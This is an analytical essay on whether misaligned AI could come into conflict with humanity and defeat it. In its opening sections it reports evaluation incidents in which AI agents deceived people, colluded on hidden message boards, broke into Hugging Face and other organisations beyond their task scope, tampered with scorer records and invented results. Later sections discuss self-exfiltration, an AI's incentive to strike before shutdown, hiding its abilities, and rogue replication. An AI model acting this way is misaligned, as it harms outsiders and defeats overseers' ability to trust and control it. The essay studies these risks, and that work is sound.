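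AISI concluded that the agents did all this to complete the task, and that the deception was a by-product. Its own mistakes had led some agents to believe that no legitimate solution existed, but others misbehaved even though they had everything they needed. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some safety filters, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. None of the agents attacked AISI's own systems. AISI can't say how far they understood that the people they were deceiving were real.

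Anthropic's experience suggests that this last point matters, and that models differ. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations that they had reason to think were part of the exercise. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes how the models responded to signs that the targets were real. The oldest model recognized that the systems were real and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest, a research prototype, decided that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. All three came from one company and had similar tasks but behaved differently, so even "Claude", the name that Anthropic's models share, does not refer to a single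 party.

Some cases look like ordinary cheating on a large scale. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, describes about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were pooling their answers to a timed research task. The researchers think these were not the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and they caution that little can be said about motives without the agents' private reasoning, which OpenAI holds. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents by May in which agents from leading developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by inventing results.

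Some of this supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary safeguards can work. A human reviewer caught the malicious code, and AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of its security alert.

But the agents did their damage in testing, before any decision about release. OpenAI researchers told the METR team that their models had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May. AISI noticed its problem on the fourth day, through general network monitoring, because nobody was watching the test itself. If a model can attack outsiders from inside a laboratory, slow adoption of AI by hospitals and banks does not protect against it.

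### Aims of their own, or too much zeal

Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". A reader of her essay suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that sharing information, hiding it and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. AISI reached much the same conclusion about its own agents.

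The comparison to an overzealous employee fits the British case better than the American one. OpenAI had instructed the agents to use only the specified flaw, and many wrote in their reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. An overzealous employee wants to get the job done, but many of these agents had decided that the job was impossible and wanted to be marked as having done it. OpenAI had no use for false passes on its own test, so the agents were misaligned. The same aim turned up in hundreds of agents with different tasks, as one would expect from training that rewards passing marks.

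The agents' aim was also very narrow. They tried to alter their records, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small successful experiments in doing so, but their target was the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the full report, says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They wrote out their schemes in reasoning that OpenAI could read and did not try to disguise it. A party that saw OpenAI as an opponent would have been more careful.

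The sacrifices are harder to explain, because an agent that gives up its own mark to help others is not pursuing its assigned task. Some agents had little to lose. Recruiting agents looked for others that had nearly used up their budgets, and one recruiter told its target that the target had already spoiled its own chances. OpenAI had also trained its models to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated their peers' requests as instructions. The investigators had no mandate to pursue that possibility. The altruism also had limits, as the agent that first proposed one of these risky experiments set one up itself, then removed it minutes before submitting its answer because it judged the danger to its own result too great.

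The group also didn't last. Activity dropped sharply when many runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know. A later wave of agents found the message board and adopted some of its customs, so the tendency to organize this way evidently outlasts any particular run. But a tendency that reappears whenever conditions suit it is different from a plan that somebody is carrying forward. For the few days it lasted, the group had a shared aim and elaborate plans, and it held together well enough to break into a company. It was competing over test scores, though, and lacked the aim beyond the test that it would have needed to compete for control of the world.

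Cotra thinks that gap could close quickly. She agrees that the agents weren't trying hard to be sneaky, but believes they easily could have been if they had focused on fooling people. In August she expected that within about six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then bring newer models into it as these appeared. The "more than 50%" figure is a feeling, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. Agents that could maintain a hidden operation also wouldn't necessarily want to. The investigation could not settle whether future agents would want to, because its terms excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. METR has asked for inquiries that would let outsiders run the models and study their training data.

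The latest evidence may be encouraging. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported in late October that Anthropic and AISI had found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models they tested, and that newer models had behaved better. The two organizations disagree about why. Training may have improved, which would mean the behaviour is a fault that engineers can correct. Or the newer models may have noticed that they were being tested, and if so, nobody yet knows how they behave when they think they aren't.

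## Whether its aims would lead to conflict with people

The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared an aim for a few days. A later AI could keep one for years and still get on well with people if what it wanted took nothing away from them. Even rivals who want the same thing usually settle for a share of it. To expect a fight, we need reasons to think both that the AI's aims would clash with ours and that the two sides would fail to reach an agreement. AI researchers have mostly argued about whether the aims would clash, while political scientists have studied why rivals fail to agree, though nearly always when the rivals are states.

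### How an AI comes to want the wrong thing

Sometimes the flaw is in the reward developers use in training. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI had assumed that a program that scored well would also race well. The program found a lagoon where targets kept reappearing and circled there to hit them. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

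Greater intelligence would not necessarily have helped. A more intelligent AI steering the boat would have recognized that OpenAI wanted it to race, but its training would still have favoured scoring points. Rendall and colleagues compare the designers of such systems to the sorcerer's apprentice, and point out that an AI might recognize what its makers wanted and still pursue the objective they gave it.

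An AI can also learn the wrong goal from a sound reward. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game whose character has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program often ran past the coin to the end, dodging obstacles just as skilfully as before. It had learned to go right. In training, this had earned the same rewards as going for the coin, so no test on the original levels could have distinguished the two goals.

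Designers can change a bad reward if they notice it, but a wrongly generalized goal is harder to catch because it becomes apparent only in a situation that training left out. For an AI with a lot of responsibility, that situation might be the first time nobody can stop it. Good behaviour in tests is also becoming weaker evidence of an AI's aims, since the most advanced systems can often recognize tests and sometimes behave differently in them.

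We can't infer from this how far an AI's aims will be from ours. A chatbot that flatters its users has learned something its makers didn't intend, but no one expects that to lead to war. Some writers hope that greater intelligence would bring an AI's aims closer to ours, because a mind that reasoned well enough would discover what is right. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would converge on the same moral views, and that an AI could know what was right without acting on it, as people often do.

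### From useful power to seized power

The usual argument that a misaligned AI would be dangerous depends on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that power, resources and survival help with almost any goal. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, illustrated it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with a robot built only to play chess. Unless its designers took special precautions, he argued, the robot would resist being turned off, because it couldn't win games while off, and would copy itself onto other machines and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly listed survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources as aims that would serve almost any goal.

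The thesis is attractive because it predicts how an AI would behave even when we do not know what the AI wants. Rendall and colleagues note that the thesis resembles a theory of international relations in which states seek power whatever their ideology, because nobody else will protect them.

But an AI that would find power useful may still not try to seize it. Money helps with nearly every human goal, yet very few people rob banks. Most people have scruples, which an AI might lack, but they also expect to get caught and have easier ways to make money, and those two reasons could apply to an AI. A contributor to an online discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* was not persuaded by this comparison, replying that a single powerful human agent who cared nothing for the freedom and welfare of everyone else would plausibly try to take control. The contributor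 admitted that the outcome becomes hard to predict if the agent is imperfectly coordinated or only partly misaligned. Most of the AI systems that anyone expects to build soon would be both.

J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, tested the thesis with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that rational agents with randomly picked desires would tend to make choices that left less to chance, kept their present desires intact and gave them more options later. He found no such tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the thesis gives only weak support to a prediction of catastrophe. But real AI systems don't get their desires at random. Training on long, difficult tasks could produce aims that require far more power than a random aim would, while training for obedience could produce aims that require less.

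An AI could also gain power without anyone else losing it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), Adam Bales distinguishes an AI gaining power from people losing it, and asks what would have to be true for the first to lead to the second. Much depends on whether the AI's aims have a natural limit. An AI that wanted to prove a particular theorem might need a building full of computers for a year. One that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible could always use another building, and would eventually want the land and electricity that people were using. Nobody knows which kind of aim training tends to produce.

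In a 2023 review of the evidence, Rose Hadshar found many real examples of systems exploiting badly specified rewards. She also found strong conceptual arguments that misaligned AI would seek power, but no public example of it doing so. There are now small examples, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face to improve their chances of a good mark. Rendall and colleagues report that 40% of AI researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

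The arguments support the conditional claim that a capable AI with open-ended aims would have a reason to take power whenever doing so was easy and safe enough. If people can make taking power difficult, the AI might do better to bargain.

### Why rivals usually settle

War destroys things that both sides want. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two governments that foresee this don't settle in advance. He imagined two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each person, and any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both.

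In a simple model of bargaining, people and an AI can both do better by agreeing on a split than by fighting. Suppose everything in dispute is worth 1, humans would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cause losses of *c* to humans and *d* to the AI. Fighting is then worth *p* − *c* to humans and 1 − *p* − *d* to the AI, so both sides would prefer any split that gives humans a share between *p* − *c* and *p* + *d*. If humans would win nine times out of ten and each side would lose 0.1 in the war, that range runs from 0.8 to 1. The range is as wide as the two sides' combined losses, so the more destructive the war would be, the more deals both sides would prefer to fighting.

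Fearon made three assumptions, which he considered mild. He assumed that there is some true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide what they are fighting over. The third is less restrictive than it sounds, because side payments or a lottery can divide almost anything. Mafia families, for example, have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Computing power and electricity are easier to divide than a throne. The assumption about gambling is less likely to hold for an AI. An AI that cared only about some enormous achievement might see little value in half the resources it needed, and would take a risk that few governments would.

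In the model, peace may also leave humans with very little. If humans had only a 10% chance of winning, the range would run from 0 to 0.2, and the AI could offer them almost nothing and still expect them to accept. By most of the tests described earlier, the AI would then have won without a war.

### How a shift in power spoils the deal

Under these assumptions, there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war, so Fearon had to explain why wars happen at all. He found two main reasons. One side may have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, or the sides may face a *commitment problem*, in which both would gain from a deal but one can't be trusted to keep it after growing stronger. Erik Gartzke replied in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute turns violent is partly a matter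 of chance. The model can therefore identify dangerous circumstances but can't predict a war.

A rapidly improving AI creates an acute commitment problem. Suppose there are two periods, each with resources worth 1, and the winner of a war keeps all the resources from then on. Humans would win a war with probability 0.9 in the first period, but only 0.1 in the second, once the AI has improved. Each side loses 0.1 if they fight.

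If humans attack now, their expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7. If they keep the peace, the AI can give them at most everything in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period, a war would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to them, so the AI would not have to concede anything. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.0 to humans, and they do better by attacking.

The AI can expect only 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from the war, and a deal that gave humans 1.8 and the AI 0.2 would leave both better off. But the AI would then have to hand over 0.8 in the second period, when it could keep everything and humans could do nothing about it. Even if it sincerely wished it could bind itself, humans would have no reason to rely on its promise.

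Nobody in this example is malicious or misinformed. Fearon emphasizes that the declining side attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Humans could therefore have a reason to destroy a rising AI without believing that it meant to kill them.

The model predicts that humans will attack if they are still strong and know what is coming, but will give in if they leave it too late. With a 0.9 chance of winning today, they would do better to attack if they expected that chance to fall below 0.8. If it had already fallen below 0.55, they would do better to take whatever the AI offered in the first period and accept little or nothing afterwards. A high enough cost of war would also make humans prefer peace. In the original example, it would have to exceed 0.8, and a society that had come to depend on AI for its food and electricity might face a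 cost that high.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several apparently different causes of war. The First World War is a partial example. German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would eventually let it do as it liked in the Balkans, and Russia could not have credibly promised to hold back. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk a war but doubts that it would have caused one by itself.

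The AI also has a motive to strike first. In the example, it would prefer peace, which would give it everything in the second period. But it can foresee that humans will do better by attacking, and if it waits for them to attack, its expected payoff is only 0.1. Suppose that a surprise move, such as secretly copying itself out of the laboratory, would raise its chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.3. Its expected payoff would then be 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it should move before anyone shuts it down. Humans can foresee this too, which gives them another reason to act quickly.

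Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In many disputes, people cooperate because a cheat can expect retaliation next time, but here the loser may not be around to retaliate. Fearon showed that, in a single dispute, no peace will hold if striking first instead of second changes a side's chance of winning by more than the combined cost of war, which would be 0.2 with the numbers above. He thought this pure case was rare among states, which had usually lived with the same weapons for years without attacking, but there is no comparable record for AI.

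An AI that nobody suspects gains by waiting, because its position improves every month. It should do nothing alarming in the meantime, as Agent-5 does in the AI 2027 scenario. Striking early makes sense only if it expects its makers to discover or replace it. But companies replace their models every few months, so an AI whose successor won't share its aims may not be able to wait long.

Hiding its abilities would also make it harder for an AI to reach a deal. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan knew that its army was much better than Russia believed. It couldn't just say so, because Russia would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. Russia refused to make real concessions to an opponent it thought was weak, and Japan attacked. Similarly, an AI that concealed its abilities to avoid retraining would get no better terms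 for strength that nobody knew it had, and revealing that strength might provoke the attack it feared.

### What a war with an AI would lack

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies Fearon's model to AI in detail and argues that many of the things that usually keep the peace between rivals would be missing. Shifts in power could be sudden, because some abilities appear abruptly as developers make models larger and because AI may speed up its own improvement. The two sides would also struggle to agree on who was likely to win, because a model's score on a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to how it would do in a war, and there has been no earlier war between people and AI to learn from. Germs and poison gas don't harm computers. Some people will be certain that an AI can only ever be a docile tool, so they will see no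 reason to offer it anything.

Once a war began, it might be hard to limit. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that enemies often limit a war by respecting obvious lines, such as a coast or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. These lines tend to hold when both sides have something similar to lose. A government that spares enemy cities hopes that the enemy will spare its own, but an AI may have no cities or civilians to protect, and its data centres may be in human cities.

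This part of the argument is weaker. If both sides would prefer a limited war and only need to agree on the limits, they can negotiate. Fearon makes a similar point about states that would each hold their fire if they expected the other to do the same. An AI that can negotiate a contract could presumably propose a list of targets to leave alone. Goldstein himself revives the physicist Leo Szilard's suggestion that enemies publish "price lists" for acts of war. People might announce which cluster of computers they would destroy for each city the AI destroyed.

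Goldstein also suggests better ways to measure what AI can do, limits on how fast it improves, and a territory for AI systems, perhaps in Antarctica, which would give the two sides a border at which to stop fighting. Limiting improvement addresses the commitment problem most directly. Fearon likewise notes that a rising state may gain by giving up some of its new strength, if that removes its rival's reason to attack. But Goldstein explains that an AI might refuse to compromise on self-improvement or an off-switch, because either compromise would change what each side could demand next. A working off-switch would weaken the AI in every later negotiation, while permission to improve itself would strengthen it. He compares these disputes to the one over the Golan Heights, high ground that would give either Israel or its neighbour a military advantage. The same objection applies to a territory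 in Antarctica, since having its own power stations would make an AI much harder to defeat.

Goldstein's analysis also applies only to AIs in a middle range of power. An AI much weaker than people is no threat, and one vastly stronger would have no reason to negotiate, because it could defeat us with almost no effort. His argument matters more the longer AI stays in between. If an intelligence explosion carried AI through that range in a few weeks, there might be no time for a war or a treaty.

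Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that writers on AI risk have worried about a machine that carries out its instructions disastrously, but have neglected one that deliberately tries to eliminate us because it sees us as a threat to its existence. If an AI and humanity could each destroy the other, he argues, the result might be all-out war, and the search for ways to control AI might cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

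Totschnig's charge of neglect is harsh on Omohundro, whom he names, since Omohundro's chess robot resists being turned off. But his warning about control has some merit, because an AI that expects people to shut it down at the first sign of disagreement has a reason to hide every disagreement. However, effective control removes the mutual vulnerability that Totschnig fears, and giving up control doesn't restore trust, because people would then depend on an AI whose aims they couldn't check. His argument is strongest against partial control that threatens an AI without being able to stop it.

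### Whether legal rights could keep the peace

If the problem is that neither side can make a believable promise, the law might help, since enforceable contracts let people make deals without trusting each other. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They choose these rights, which corporations already have, to protect humans rather than to benefit the AI.

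Salib and Goldstein begin with current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. If an AI shares 40% of its owner's goals, the owner will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI has a reason to resist, its resistance alarms the government, and the government tries harder to shut it down. They model this as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

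Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects people to turn it off and has nothing more to lose. A right not to be shut down would not help much either. People could not credibly promise to respect it as AI grew more powerful, and whatever the AI gained from it, people would lose. They also reject a peace treaty, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, the destroyed side could not enforce it.

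Their alternative is a great many small bargains. People might give an AI some computing power for its own projects in return for a cure for a cancer. Each bargain would be small enough for a court to enforce and would leave both sides a little better off. Over time, the expected gains from future trade would exceed anything either side could win by fighting. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines and damages could deter it as they deter companies.

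People can trade with an AI only if they have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on the principle of *comparative advantage*. For example, a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. An AI that was better than people at everything might likewise pay them to do its less valuable work.

The principle shows that trading with people can be better than ignoring them, but not that it is better than taking what they own. A strong enough AI could use the land and electricity that keep its human workers alive for something it valued more. In the two-period example, peace would have to bring humans a further 0.7 from trade before they did better not to attack. The prospect of future trade encourages cooperation only while both sides expect to need each other, so humans would also have to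 believe that the AI would still prefer trade in the second period, when it could easily win a war.

The payments could make matters worse. An AI would need computing power to copy or improve itself, so paying it with computing power would speed up the shift in power that causes the commitment problem. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge the worry that AI systems would use their rights to gain power, but argue that this is less likely than it seems because the rights also give AI better reasons to keep the peace. They describe the rights as a foundation for other laws, including duties for AI, and don't claim that the rights would be enough by themselves.

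People might also break their promises to AIs. A legislature that lets AIs own property can later confiscate it, and would be tempted to if AIs became very rich. Salib and Goldstein use this kind of objection against a right not to be shut down, and it has some force against their own proposal. They would reply that people lose by ending a trade that benefits them, but not by revoking a right that only burdens them. The distinction is fair, but governments have often seized profitable foreign businesses and accepted the loss of later investment.

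They think political rights for AI are probably unnecessary. In his own paper, Goldstein is more open to them and suggests making AI systems citizens of democracies or helping them found a democratic state, since democracies very rarely fight one another. Citizenship would raise the question of whether each copy of an AI should get a vote, since an AI could copy itself many times before an election.

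The comparison with corporations is the most persuasive part of the proposal, but it also suggests that legal rights and profitable trade do not always keep an entity from seizing power. The English East India Company could own property, make contracts and sue, and it traded profitably in India for about a century and a half. In 1765, after its army had defeated the Mughal emperor and his allies, the Company took over the right to collect the taxes of Bengal.

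## Whether an AI could defeat every state and company

An AI that wanted power would have to recruit, deceive or frighten people until it no longer needed them, because it has no hands and somebody else owns the computers it runs on. Even the East India Company, which started out stronger than such an AI would, needed help to conquer Bengal. Most of its soldiers were Indian, Indian bankers lent it money, and at the Battle of Plassey in 1757 one of the enemy's commanders had agreed beforehand to hold back his troops.

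An AI has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is large enough to overcome all opposition. That depends partly on whether its opponents act together. Ten governments that could stop an AI together may fail to if each waits for the others. An AI could also cause a catastrophe without a decisive advantage. The researcher Kaj Sotala calls a lead large enough to do this a *major strategic advantage*, whether or not it is large enough to rule the world.

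### What an AI would need

A misaligned AI would first have to escape its developer, which can inspect it, retrain it or delete it. It could copy its weights to computers elsewhere, or stay where it is and corrupt the people and programs that watch it. Copying itself out takes skill at breaking into networks, which AI systems are acquiring quickly. AISI built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control, and estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. AISI reported that by May a newer version was finishing in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had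 completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These networks had nobody defending them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that they also had no security monitoring and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI is now building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The break-in at Hugging Face in July suggests that at least some real companies are vulnerable too.

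An escaped copy would also have to find a computer to run on, pay for it and keep itself going. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) tested these skills separately. Models could rent computing power and copy weights out of a weakly protected system, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up a lasting base. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), whose figures predate Mythos Preview, success on self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. But the tasks were simplified, and AISI thought models were unlikely to complete the whole sequence in the real world.

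A rogue AI would find it harder to get enough computing power than to get its first computer. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence could easily spread copies of itself through the internet, as computer viruses do. But a virus is small and runs on almost anything, while today's strongest models need expensive, specialized chips that use a lot of electricity, and the chips' owners might notice the unauthorized use. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR found no decisive barrier to a large population of rogue AIs. They thought rogue AIs might pay for chips through fraud and hide the chips at many small sites. Even so, rogue AIs would probably have far less computing power than the AI companies, whose models would keep improving.

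A friendly government could provide much more, including electricity, chips and an army. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI might send its source code to governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain" and promise to help them dominate the world. A government that accepted could also switch the AI off, at least at first.

Money is probably the easiest thing to get. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, so skilled hackers can already raise large sums without a bank. An AI could use the money to pay people, many of whom would not know who they were working for. It might also persuade people to help. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers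 at raising real donations. Getting a stranger to give to charity is much easier than getting an engineer to betray her employer, and when an AI agent pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code in July, the maintainer refused. But an AI can ask thousands of people and needs only a few to agree, although each person it asks adds to the risk that someone goes to the police.

If governments resisted, the AI would need some means of coercion. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could break into critical systems or steal sensitive information. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon worries that AGI would put biological and chemical weapons within reach of individuals and small groups. That would presumably include an AI with a few human helpers. He adds that producing and delivering such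 weapons on a large scale is difficult, and easier to detect than learning how to make them. Making a threat would also expose the AI and give the threatened government a good reason to start shutting down data centres.

Becoming independent of human labour would probably take an AI the longest. To survive without people, it would need robots that could run power stations, mine metals, make chips and build more robots. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on thousands of suppliers. However, an AI that already controlled governments could have people build the robot economy for it, as Agent-5 does in AI 2027. Companies are also trying to build capable robots anyway.

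### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think we can predict that an AI would win without knowing how it would meet these requirements. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, so a superintelligence would end up with strange preferences that nobody chose. They think almost any such preferences would be easier to satisfy in a world without us, and that we would lose a conflict with it. They compare such a conflict to a game against the best chess program, where you can be sure you will lose without knowing which moves will beat you. They expect a superintelligence to win through areas that people understand poorly, where it could use methods we don't know exist.

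The chess comparison assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. Even the best program can't checkmate an opponent with only a king. An AI that could only exchange text with a suspicious owner would be close to that position, while one that ran factories and advised generals would have most of the pieces. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that companies are voluntarily giving AIs this kind of power, and that a superintelligence could persuade its owner to give it more.

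They illustrate the argument with a story, which they don't offer as a forecast. A company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, overnight on 200,000 chips to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable, which reasons in a form that people can't read, concludes that it could get more of what it wants without supervision. It plans its answers so that the next round of training won't remove its aims. After Galvanic starts renting Sable out to businesses, copies steal its weights and set up elsewhere. They acquire money and human helpers while trying to stay hidden. Sable still needs people to run the world's industry, so it doesn't kill everyone immediately. It releases an engineered virus that later causes cancer in many of those infected, then makes itself indispensable by designing treatments and helping robots take over the work of the dead. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to build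 what it needs without people and uses up the Earth.

Reviewers mostly criticised the speed of the change. Clara Collier objected in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a sudden leap in ability but hardly defend it. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, made a similar complaint and added that they treat imperfect alignment as if it were catastrophic misalignment. He argued that if AI improves gradually, researchers can study misbehaviour in weaker systems and use those systems to help make the next ones safe. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and shares much of Yudkowsky and Soares's worry, thought the technical breakthrough at the start of Sable's story made it sound more like science fiction.

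Yudkowsky and Soares answer that gradual progress doesn't remove the main difficulty. At some point there will be a first AI that could kill everyone if it tried, and safety methods tested only on AIs that couldn't will have to work the first time on that one. This is a real problem, but it doesn't make failure nearly certain. Engineers often succeed on the first try when they can test the parts and leave a wide margin for error. Gradual progress gives them more chances to do both, though how many depends on how fast AI improves.

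### Small forces that defeated large societies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532. Kokotajlo argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that such conquests show that a fairly modest advantage in technology and experience can let a small group far from home defeat a society of millions.

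The Spaniards had a lot of help. Tens of thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies, especially the Tlaxcalans, did most of the fighting for Cortés, and smallpox killed a large part of the population during the war. The Incas had just fought a civil war over the succession. An AI might find similar divisions to exploit, since the United States and China already distrust each other, but it would have to be cautious about spreading disease while it still needed human workers.

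The famous conquests are also a biased sample. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and four survived. The Mapuche of southern Chile held off the Spanish for more than two centuries. Even Pizarro's conquest took longer than it seems, because an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

Cortés could feed his men on local maize without the Aztecs' approval, whereas an AI would depend on electricity supplied by its opponents. The Aztecs also couldn't inspect or retrain Cortés beforehand. The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they conquered, so their victories are evidence about weapons, disease and alliances, and very little about what superior intelligence could do by itself. The conquests are good evidence that outnumbering an opponent doesn't guarantee safety, but we can't use them to estimate how likely an AI would be to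 win.

### How fast AI could pull ahead

A company three months ahead of its rivals has an ordinary commercial lead. But if its AI made research ten times faster, three months would bring two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The leader might then develop weapons or hacking methods that its rivals had no time to counter. An escaped AI that could improve itself at that rate might gain the same advantage over everyone.

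In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that progress will be anything like this fast. He examines the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad objects that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that very fast growth usually levels off. For example, a well-known model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026.

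He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry added enough money and labour to offset an eighteen-fold drop in research productivity.

The chip industry had to train and pay its extra researchers, while an AI company could copy AI researchers. Economists often write the speed of technical progress as δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>, where *A* is the level of the technology, *L* is the number of researchers, *λ* measures how much extra researchers help, *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *δ* is a constant. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls over time. But if the researchers are AIs, *L* is computing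 power multiplied by *A*, because a more efficient program lets the same chips do more research. The exponent on *A* then becomes 1 + *λ* − *β*. If *λ* is greater than *β*, each improvement in this model speeds up the next enough for growth to become infinite in a finite time.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, thinks this result depends too much on treating progress as continuous. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that each round of improvement takes time, which he calls the *generation time*. Suppose an AI's ability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of its current ability, giving 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and so on. If each round takes a year, ability is still finite at the end of every year. It can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds get shorter fast enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. For example, if the first round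 takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could shorten the rounds without limit. A new software wrapper for a model may take seconds to design, but better methods of initial training take months, and replacing the current way of printing chips would take decades. He suggests that growth might speed up as AI replaces human researchers, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once machines do all the work, and then level off. Nobody who models these explosions expects infinite intelligence, so this argument is less reassuring than it might seem. Ord warns that even ten years of progress every year could be dangerous, and that a misaligned AI doing the research could corrupt all its successors.

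In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how strong the loop is now. Two of them work at METR. They asked when progress would keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. In past data, multiplying the computing power used in training by about 2.7 has come with a gain of 6.5 points. They calculate that, for progress to keep accelerating, each extra point would have to make research about 15% more productive. This assumes that better algorithms work as well as more computing power, and that algorithms improve in proportion to research effort.

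Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at around 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after a period in which its models had gained 16 points, which works out to about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers were probably exaggerating, so the true figure may be lower. But the return may also have risen recently, which the average wouldn't show. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, the recent return would be 19%, which is above the threshold. They believe the return is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

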